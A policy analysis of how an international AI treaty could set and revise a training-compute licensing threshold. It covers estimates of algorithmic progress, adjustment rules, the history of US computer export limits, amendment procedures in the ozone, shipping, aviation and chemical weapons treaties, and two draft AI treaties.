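There are fewer developers than models, but how many fewer is uncertain. If the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale. Kumar and Manning note that up to 20 could if it takes 5%. They expect the number of developers to grow, and mention xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers. Lower thresholds cover more developers, and the number covered then depends on how many models each developer releases. The median forecast is 32 new models above 10^25 in 2026, which would mean eight developers if each released four that year and 16 if each released two.

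Few countries have developers at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. For now, a threshold near the frontier would therefore require licences mainly in those two countries.

With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 without a licence, while OpenAI, Meta and xAI would have needed one for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3. At 10^24 FLOP, all four developers would have needed one. A training run of that size costs little more than a million dollars, which companies and universities in many other countries could afford. Those countries' governments would then have developers to license and a direct interest in how the treaty's members set and change the threshold.

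## Adjusting the threshold for algorithmic progress

A threshold has to fall as training methods improve if it is to keep covering the same capability. Members could write this reduction into the treaty as a simple formula, but they would struggle to agree on the rate because published central estimates of the yearly improvement range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods relative to a base year. If methods become nine times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP has the same effective compute as a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the base year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. On these figures,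 better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year, nearly as much as the 3.75 from chips and investment together.

To keep the threshold at the same effective compute every year, members could use this index:

threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ g^t

Here g is the yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year.

### How researchers estimate g

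The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They start from a scaling law:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more in later years, and looked for the growth rate that best fit the record. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This makes g about 2.7 (usually rounded to 3), with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

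This estimate covers only past progress in pre-training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of error. No single benchmark test stays useful for long, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale that gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. They then split a model's capability, C, into a part due to compute and a part due to methods:

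C = k × log(compute) + b

The slope k shows how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute with the same methods. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, a year. Because k is in the exponent, small changes in k greatly change this estimate. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

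MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute other developers need to match a known capability falls. For each of 12 capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

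The slopes of these lines vary widely, from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. Leaving out two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowers the average from 57 to 44, although the median stays at 16. A reader who commented on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the method overestimated progress, because developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to answering. But the reader accepted that 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up progress. MIRI expected 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

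Newer estimates still differ widely. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though its author admits that the guess could change from day to day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, from the falling price of running openly available models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability. At a g of 3, that gap equals almost four years of progress, so no single value of g describes every developer.

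The right estimate also depends on what members want to prevent. If they fear the spread of a known danger, they need the catch-up rate, because it determines how soon a smaller developer could reproduce a dangerous model. Part of that rate comes from distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of the training compute. But distillation doesn't let a developer surpass the original model, so members who mainly fear unprecedented capabilities could use a lower g than MIRI's.

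### Whether one rate fits every threshold

The index is based on the assumption that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

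Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When they extended the trend to the scale of 2023 models, the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and data together accounted for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more compute in larger runs.

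If this is right, a threshold of 10^22 FLOP should fall more slowly than one of 10^26, and the correct g would shrink as the threshold fell. The measured rate would also depend on which older method researchers chose for comparison, so the treaty would have to name one. A ban on large runs might even slow progress by preventing developers from working at the scale where new methods help most.

But the evidence for this is thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute the researchers draw conclusions about, and they left out post-training. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether gains depend on scale. Negotiators shouldn't count on slower progress at low thresholds, but they have good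 reason not to apply the same g to every threshold for decades.

### What the index would do to 10^25

The table applies the index to a starting threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The last column gives the cost of a run at the three-year threshold, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

| Yearly gain, g | Estimate | After one year | After three years | Time for a tenfold fall | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
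| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years | $520,000 |
| 6 | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 years | $65,000 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1 year | $14,000 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months | $3,400 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months | $65 |

At a g of 3, the three-year threshold still exempts hobbyists, although even 10^25 is below the detection limit for a concealed run. At a g of 60, a single H100 could reach the three-year threshold in about 33 hours. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

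Members could also try to reduce g, for instance with the restrictions on research that MIRI proposes. If those restrictions cut g from 3 to 1.5, the threshold would only have to fall to 3 × 10^24 in three years.

### Lower it or raise it

Lowering the threshold keeps it at a fixed capability but brings in more and more developers. After three years at a g of 3, the index would require a licence for projects that cost half a million dollars, which many universities and startups could afford. At a g of 6, it would by then cover projects that cost as much as one employee. The licensing body would have to examine them all, though most would be years behind the frontier.

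If members instead let the threshold rise with the largest training runs, at about fivefold a year, it would reach 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years. Only the biggest developers would need a licence. But with methods 27 times as efficient, an unlicensed run just below the threshold would have about 3,400 times the effective compute of the original limit. Anyone with half a million dollars could train, without official review, the kind of model that needed a licence when the treaty was signed. Epoch AI describes the same worry about biological weapons, that soon after frontier models can help novices make them, the novices may be able to afford to train such models themselves.

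Heim and Koessler call this a regulatory dilemma, and EU law does not resolve it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Act also compares models with the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler interpret this as a moving frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold. They also think the reference to hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips don't make a model of a given size more dangerous.

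A treaty could set a reporting threshold that falls with the index and a licensing threshold that rises with the frontier. Governments would then know about smaller projects without having to approve each one. This works only if models between the two thresholds are safe enough to train without a licence.

Better defences are a sounder reason to raise the licensing threshold than a heavy workload, because they reduce the harm a given model can do. If an attacker's model needs h times as much effective compute each year as the year before to do the same damage, the threshold should be multiplied by h ÷ g each year, where g is the yearly growth factor from algorithmic progress. If g is 3 and h is 2, a threshold of 10^25 would fall only to about 3 × 10^24 after three years. It would stay the same if h were 3, and rise if defences improved faster.

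Nobody has measured h, and it probably differs from one danger to another. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that can exploit only known software flaws does little harm once everyone has fixed them. Members could make these fixes a relaxation condition, which is agreed in advance and allows the threshold to rise once it is met. Testers might have to show that models just above the threshold could no longer break into up-to-date systems. Officials would also have to check that the fixes had reached poorer countries, since attackers can choose the weakest target.

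### Four ways to move the number

Under a fixed schedule, members agree on g at signature and the threshold falls by that factor every year without further evidence. Nobody can influence the adjustment by hiding methods or manipulating tests, and it happens without delay. But an error in g compounds. If members choose 3 and the true rate is 6, the threshold is twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three. If methods stop improving, it is 27 times too low after three years.

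A formula based on benchmark results could correct such errors. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a basket of goods, and Heim and Koessler suggest that a basket of benchmarks could be used to measure effective compute in a similar way. The technical body would choose a reference model, test new models each year, and set the threshold at the smallest amount of compute any developer had used to match the reference model.

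The body would need to know how much compute was used to train the models it tests, but licence applications would supply this only for runs above the threshold. Because the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, the most informative models are those below it, so the treaty would need to require developers to report compute for those runs too. Developers with unusually efficient methods could keep their best models out of the tests.

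Developers could also deliberately underperform on the basket to make progress look slow, and governments would argue over what goes into it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithmic gains look small, because early models could have reached it with somewhat more compute, while a hard target makes the gains look enormous. Ho and colleagues note that even splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight in their method.

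A formula would also adjust the threshold late or in response to false signals. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but they also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If the threshold changed with every detected acceleration, developers might need a licence because of a statistical error. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now, partly because outsiders lack the access and expertise to measure it.

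A relative rule needs no estimate of g. The licensing body would know the size of the largest run from the developer's application, unless the run took place in secret or outside the treaty. A developer could raise everyone's threshold by training a needlessly large model, but if the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, raising it from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP would take a run costing about $2.8 billion. Quarterly updates would keep the delay short. The rule's main fault is that the threshold would rise even as known dangers took less compute to reproduce.

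Experts with discretion could consider things a formula leaves out, such as better defences, confidential information about methods, or a model that someone trained only to move the threshold. But the governments that appointed them might pressure them, and the estimates of g show how far honest experts can disagree. Heim and Koessler want regulators to review their thresholds at least every couple of months. An international body could easily take much longer, as the IAEA has with its significant quantities.

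Combining a schedule with expert discretion would probably work better than any of these alone. The threshold would fall threefold a year by default, and the technical body could correct it in either direction after publishing its evidence. If the experts couldn't agree, the threshold would still fall on schedule. Members would have to decide whose votes could overrule the default. They would also have to set a minimum threshold, because below some level inspectors could no longer check compliance.

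### What happened to the limits on computer exports

American limits on computer exports are a real example of a computing threshold that officials kept revising. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed, because foreign militaries could use fast machines to design weapons. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, record these limits:

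| Date of the change or its announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 on are for countries such as China and Russia, where military buyers faced lower limits until 2000. GAO, the audit office of Congress, confirms the August 2000 limit, and its *Export Controls* (2002) confirms the last two. Officials raised the limit seven times in ten years, roughly doubling it each year on average.

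They did so mainly because fast computers had become easy to buy. The 2002 limit matched the speed of a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium chips. By 2004, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so exporters would have needed a licence to sell many ordinary office computers to China under the 1996 limit. American manufacturers also argued that if they couldn't sell such computers, foreign competitors would.

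GAO found that officials had concentrated on which computers were available and had not shown which military uses they wanted to prevent at each speed. According to IT World Canada, GAO also concluded that the 2002 increase relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations. The limit had risen as faster computers came on the market, and older military uses had become accessible as a result. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, with a 958 MTOPS supercomputer, and by 1994 the limit was already above that speed.

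MTOPS also became a poor measure. Buyers could link many small computers, none of which needed a licence, into a powerful cluster. GAO reported in December 2000 that such clusters had made the controls ineffective, and called MTOPS outdated and invalid. The measure did not reflect memory speed or the connections between processors. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments had reached a similar conclusion in 1995.

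The replacement, "adjusted peak performance", counts floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of governments that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, approved it in December 2005. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) shows that the United States had adopted it by June 2006. Officials had taken more than ten years to replace a measure that their own advisers had criticised, and critics complained that the new one was just another measure of speed.

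Ordinary changes also took time to pass from the Wassenaar Arrangement into American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) implemented the December 2002 revisions a year later. The group agreed on another increase in December 2009, but the president's report on it did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. At a g of 6, a 14-month delay would leave an AI threshold about eight times too high.

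Manufacturers wanted each increase in the export limit, so officials raised it often. An index for algorithmic progress would lower the threshold, and the developers it newly covered would have strong reason to oppose it. A treaty that included all the main AI countries would at least weaken the manufacturers' argument that foreign competitors would make the sale instead.

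## Legal procedures for changing a number in a treaty

American officials could raise their limit on computer exports by changing a national regulation. Changing a number in the main text of a treaty can take years unless the treaty includes a faster procedure. Several older treaties include such procedures, and their records give a rough idea of how much time each would save.

### What happens by default

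The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 39, the parties to a treaty may amend it by agreement. Article 40 gives every party the right to take part in negotiating an amendment, but the amendment binds only those that join it. Between a party that joins and one that doesn't, the old text still applies.

Suppose countries A, B and C have a treaty with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A and B agree to lower it to 3 × 10^24, and C declines. Developers in C can then train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP without a licence, and neither A nor B has legal grounds to complain. If D joins later, it is bound by the new threshold in its relations with A and B and by the old one in its relations with C, unless it declares otherwise. In practice D would probably apply the lower threshold to all its developers, but any of them could move a training run to C.

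Such splits are common in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members add new chemicals by amendment, and each country has to ratify each amendment separately. Of 191 parties, 186 had ratified the 1990 amendment, 178 the 1992 amendment, 157 the 1997 amendment and 132 the 1999 amendment, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). The 1999 amendment entered into force in 2002, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), but almost a third of the parties had still not ratified it eight years after negotiators agreed on it.

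Some amendments never take effect. In October 1971 the assembly of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted changes to the convention on load lines, the marks that show how deeply a ship may sit in the water. The changes needed acceptance by two-thirds of the member governments, and i-law's *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* lists them as not yet in force.

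Negotiators can avoid the default amendment rules by writing their own into the treaty, since the defaults apply only where a treaty has none. *Article 39*, a chapter in a legal commentary on the Vienna Convention, describes Article 39 as largely residual and notes that states may agree on their own amendment procedure.

### Four faster procedures

The Montreal Protocol has a second procedure, called adjustment, for changing the limits on chemicals it already covers. UNEP's *Article 2* gives the rules in paragraph 9. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus and, if that fails, can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, and normally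 takes effect six months after the official notification.

On 7 December 1995, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used its adjustment procedure to cut a figure in the formula that caps the use of HCFCs, a group of refrigerant chemicals, from 3.1 to 2.8 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The change took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). By 2007 the parties had made adjustments six times. The last of these, in UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, brought forward the freeze on HCFCs in developing countries to 2013. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment. A compute treaty with the same two procedures could change its threshold quickly but would need full ratification to add, say, a capability test.

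The IMO's main safety convention, known as SOLAS, uses tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reproduces the procedure. Governments receive a proposal at least six months before the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it, and two-thirds of those voting there must approve it. Governments then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a shorter period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends, for everyone except the objectors.

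Amendments usually enter into force about a year and a half after they are adopted. In a list by the Hong Kong Marine Department, those that the committee adopted between December 2010 and May 2014 all entered into force 18 to 20 months later. If a government objects to an amendment, other members no longer have to recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers. The tonnage rule protects the largest shipping nations. If a compute treaty applied the same rule to AI chips, any country with half of the world's chips could block a change alone.

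The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) puts its technical standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Article 90 lets its Council, a body of 36 elected member states, adopt or amend an annex by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of ICAO's member states disapprove. Article 38 lets a country that finds a standard impracticable file a "difference" and keep its own rule. For an amended standard, the country has 60 days to give notice. In March 2017 the Council adopted a limit on carbon dioxide emissions from new aircraft designs. The annex applied from January 2018, but the limit covered new designs only from 2020.

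This right to file differences would work badly for a compute threshold, because developers could move their training runs to any country that kept the higher number.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments list the most dangerous chemicals in schedules, which determine what a country must declare and let inspectors see. *Article XV* of the convention makes the main text very hard to amend. An amendment fails if a single state votes against it, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it before it takes effect for anyone. The schedules have a separate procedure:

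1. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) evaluates a proposal within 60 days.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved.
4. If any state objects, the full Conference of member states decides at its next session, by consensus if it can and by a two-thirds vote if it can't.
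5. An approved change normally takes effect for all states 180 days after the official notification.

### Adding novichok

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its schedules of chemicals in 2019, more than 20 years after it entered into force. In March 2018, someone used a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, in the English city of Salisbury. A second exposure nearby in June led to a death. The schedules did not include the chemical. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that on 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents.

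The Executive Council recommended the change after 90 days, on 14 January 2019, and a state then objected. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia opposed the proposal at first and changed its position once other members accepted additions that Russia had proposed. The Conference adopted both sets of changes by consensus on 27 November. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), notification followed on 10 December 2019 and the changes entered into force on 7 June 2020.

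The whole process took 600 days, 317 of them between the Council's recommendation and the Conference's decision. If nobody had objected, the change could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier. The objection gave Russia more time and probably a better deal, but it did not allow Russia to stay outside the change.

No country had to ratify the change, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) notes. But governments still had to review their own laws, and the change did not always take effect domestically on the treaty date. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) lists 5 February 2021 as the date it came into force for Canada, one of the three countries that had proposed it.

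| Procedure | Who approves a change | Who can object | Delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | All parties, by consensus or a two-thirds vote with majorities in both country groups | Nobody, after the vote | 6 months from notification | HCFC figure cut from 3.1 to 2.8, in force 8 months after adoption |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | Two-thirds of the governments voting in the safety committee | Over a third of governments, or half of world tonnage, can block it; a single objector stays out | At least 18 months from the start of the objection period | Amendments of May 2014, in force 19 months later |
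| ICAO annex | Two-thirds of the Council | A majority of members can block it; any member can file a difference | At least 3 months | Carbon dioxide standard, applicable 10 months after adoption |
| Chemical schedules | Executive Council if nobody objects, otherwise the Conference | Any state can force a Conference decision, which then binds it | 180 days from notification | Novichok, in force 20 months after the proposal |

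### The European Union's shortcut

EU members have already delegated the power to change a compute threshold, though only within a union that has its own parliament and courts. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission amends the 10^25 FLOP threshold by adopting a delegated act, a regulation made under powers granted in a law.

The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. An objection from either institution stops the act. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, which renews every five years unless one of them opposes the renewal. No single member state can veto the change or keep the old number.

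The Commission does not appear to have used this power. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, includes a ninth prohibited practice that legislators added in 2026 but mentions no change to the 10^25 figure. This is weak evidence, because the overview doesn't discuss the threshold and a formal review could be under way. The EU's example shows that governments will accept such a procedure, but it doesn't yet show how fast the procedure works.

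### Why governments resist delegation

If a committee can change a treaty's number after a government joins, the government may end up bound by a rule it would have refused. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an expert council that decides when limits on AI can be relaxed. Member governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter most, for example by giving more weight to mass unemployment than to AI systems that escape human control, or they might all be more or less cautious than the council. Finke expects governments to see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty and to be less willing to join.

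He also thinks that sovereignty matters less to governments that take the danger seriously. Members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty accepted inspections that would otherwise have seemed too expensive or intrusive, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments ready to license AI training by treaty would presumably hold a similar belief about AI, but they could still distrust a committee on which their rivals had votes.

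Legislatures may also object to a threshold that can change without their approval. In many countries, parliament must approve a treaty before the government can ratify it. If the threshold later falls from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP, universities and small firms will need licences under a rule that parliament never voted on. The US Senate would be especially sensitive to this. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which the comprehensive nuclear test ban did not get.

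American courts have raised a further doubt. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged an Environmental Protection Agency rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that the Montreal Protocol restricts. At a 2004 meeting, the protocol's parties had allowed some critical uses for 2005. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, they capped new production at 30% of each country's 1991 level and required countries to meet any further need from existing stocks. The council argued that the agency's rule allowed more new production than the parties had permitted.

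The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim. It treated the parties' later decisions as political commitments between governments, which American courts could not enforce. If the decisions were binding law, the court reasoned, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body or let a treaty be changed without the Senate's consent, and either would raise serious constitutional problems.

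The ruling concerned decisions about exemptions, not the formal adjustments under Article 2(9), and it did not release the United States from its obligations to other countries. Congress had dealt with adjustments separately by including them in the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol. It could do the same for a compute treaty by ordering an agency to apply whatever threshold the treaty's members adopted, though opponents could still challenge that law as an unconstitutional delegation. Having the agency adopt each new number through its own rule-making would be safer but slower, and a later administration might decline to act.

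### Limits on the power to change the number

Negotiators can answer part of the objection by limiting how far a technical body may move the threshold. A treaty might allow any level between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, with no more than a threefold change in a year. Legislators would then know the strictest and loosest rules they were approving, and any level outside the range would need a full amendment. An American law that fixed such a range would probably be easier to defend in court, since Congress itself would have set the limits.

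The permitted yearly change must at least match the yearly efficiency gain, or the threshold will fall too slowly.

Treaties usually address concerns about sovereignty by letting governments object to changes. In shipping and aviation, a government that objects can keep its own rule, while under the Chemical Weapons Convention an objection only moves the decision to a larger body. The Convention's approach is much better for a compute threshold, because it lets every government object without creating a place where developers can avoid the new number. It also avoids the deadlock possible in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where every change needs consensus. A government could still object to every change just to delay it, but a treaty could discourage this by applying the proposed threshold provisionally until the Conference decides.

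Periodic review helps less than its popularity suggests. The IAEA repeatedly reviewed its significant quantities and kept the same values. The EU's version is stronger because the power to revise the threshold comes up for renewal every five years, and either the Parliament or the Council can end it. A treaty that set an expiry date for this power would need a rule about what happens to the threshold afterwards. If the threshold stayed at its last value, a government that wanted a loose limit could wait for the power to expire.

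### From 10^25 to 3 × 10^24

Suppose members want to lower a threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP because methods have improved. This change makes up for about 13 months of progress if efficiency triples each year, or about six months if it increases tenfold each year.

The next table gives the estimated time from a formal proposal to the day the new number applies. The last two columns show how low the threshold would have to be on that day to cover the capability that was achievable with 10^25 FLOP when members made the proposal.

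| Procedure | Basis of the estimate | Time | Level needed at a gain of 3 | Level needed at a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | 6 months' notice, then at least 2 years, as for the 1999 ozone amendment | 30 months or more | 6.4 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| SOLAS tacit acceptance | 6 months' notice, then 19 months | 25 months | 10^24 | 8.3 × 10^22 |
| ICAO annex | ICAO's usual timetable from first review to application | 24 months | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
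| Chemical schedules, with an objection | Novichok | 20 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Ozone adjustment | 6 months' notice, then 8 months as in 1995–96 | 14 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Chemical schedules, no objection | 90 days to a recommendation, 90 to object, 180 of delay | 12 months | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| EU delegated act | 3 months to prepare, 3 to object | 6 months | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

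At a gain of 3, a threshold of 3 × 10^24 would be low enough when it took effect only under the EU procedure, or under the chemical procedure if there were no objection. An ozone adjustment would take slightly too long. At a gain of 10, only the EU procedure would be fast enough, and its estimate includes an optimistic guess about how quickly the Commission would prepare the act. Some of the other procedures could also take longer than estimated. For example, the ozone parties normally meet once a year, so a proposal that missed the six-month deadline might wait another year unless they called a special meeting.

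Members could allow for the delay by proposing a lower number from the start. With a 20-month procedure, they would choose 1.6 × 10^24 instead of 3 × 10^24 if they expected a gain of 3. If they expected a gain of 10, they would choose 2.2 × 10^23, about a seventh of the number for a gain of 3. An error in the forecast matters more when the procedure is longer.

Developers move faster than most of these procedures. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took four months, according to Finke. A company could build one at that speed, train a model on it for three months and release the model before any of the treaty procedures in the table had finished.

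The delay between approval and entry into force would also give developers time to start runs early. A site with 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation needs about 12 days to perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so during a 180-day delay it could finish 15 runs that the new threshold would cover. Under SOLAS, amendments on ship structure normally apply only to ships whose construction starts after the amendment takes effect. A similar exemption for training runs would encourage developers to start as many as possible before the deadline.

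The novichok change raised the same problem on a smaller scale. The convention had no explicit deadline for declaring a facility that was already working with a newly listed chemical, so the OPCW secretariat derived one from the rules on annual declarations. It chose 2 October 2020, almost four months after the change took effect. The AI treaty itself should specify what happens to a training run that is under way when the compute threshold changes. It could let the run continue but require a licence before the model is released.

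Most of the time in these procedures is spent waiting, so members could shorten them and still keep the right to object. Suppose a compute treaty copied the chemical procedure and kept its 90 days for evaluation and recommendation, but cut the objection period and the final delay to 30 days each. An undisputed change would take five months. At a gain of 3, a threshold of 3 × 10^24 would then stay low enough for about eight months before members had to lower it again. The Conference would have to be able to meet at short notice to settle objections. Members' laws would also have to adopt the new number automatically, or some countries would apply it months after the others.

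## Revision rules in draft AI treaties

On paper, two recent draft AI treaties allow faster threshold changes than the ozone, shipping or chemical weapons treaties do. Officials under the drafts could lower the threshold the same day they see a danger, but governments would have to confirm the change a month later and may disagree.

### Thirty days, then two vetoes

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets up a technical body, led by a director-general, and an Executive Council that at first consists of only the United States and China. For an ordinary change, the technical body proposes a new threshold and either government can veto it. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can change the threshold immediately. The director-general can also make urgent changes to the size at which groups of chips need monitoring and to the limits on AI research. An urgent change lapses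 after thirty days unless both governments approve it.

The draft does not clearly guarantee the thirty days. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, with no express exception for urgent ones, so a government might be able to cancel a cut the day after the director-general made it. The draft also leaves unclear whether an ordinary change takes effect if neither government reacts, because one article lets the technical body "modify" thresholds and another lets it "propose" changes.

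Other members can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the council can adopt amendments, even to the main text. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that fewer governments have to agree to a change. They also argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty against short-term pressure to relax it, but this requirement makes the threshold just as hard to tighten.

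The draft partly makes up for this by letting either government be stricter on its own. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP. If the council can't agree to lower the ban from 10^24, either government can still have its inspectors reject the largest runs below that limit. Neither can block runs below 10^22, which need no approval, so a deadlock over the 10^22 threshold does more damage than one over the ban.

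### A council of fifteen

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a closely related draft treaty. The draft uses the same FLOP thresholds but gives the decisions to different people. Under Article III, the council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues | Book-site draft |
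|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change to a threshold | Either council member can veto it | Majority of votes cast, after 24 hours without consensus |
| Urgent change | Thirty days, then both governments must approve | Thirty days, then a majority must approve |
| Exception for a type of project | Technical body, subject to either veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Amendment of the main text | Consensus of the council | Acceptance by every member, or no rejection within 90 days if the council recommends it |
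| No reply to an application for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The run can't start | Approval after 30 days, unless the agency extends the period |

Ten members make a quorum on the larger council, so six votes could change the threshold, even with the United States and China both opposed. This avoids deadlock, but the two countries with the most advanced AI industries would probably not sign a treaty with that rule.

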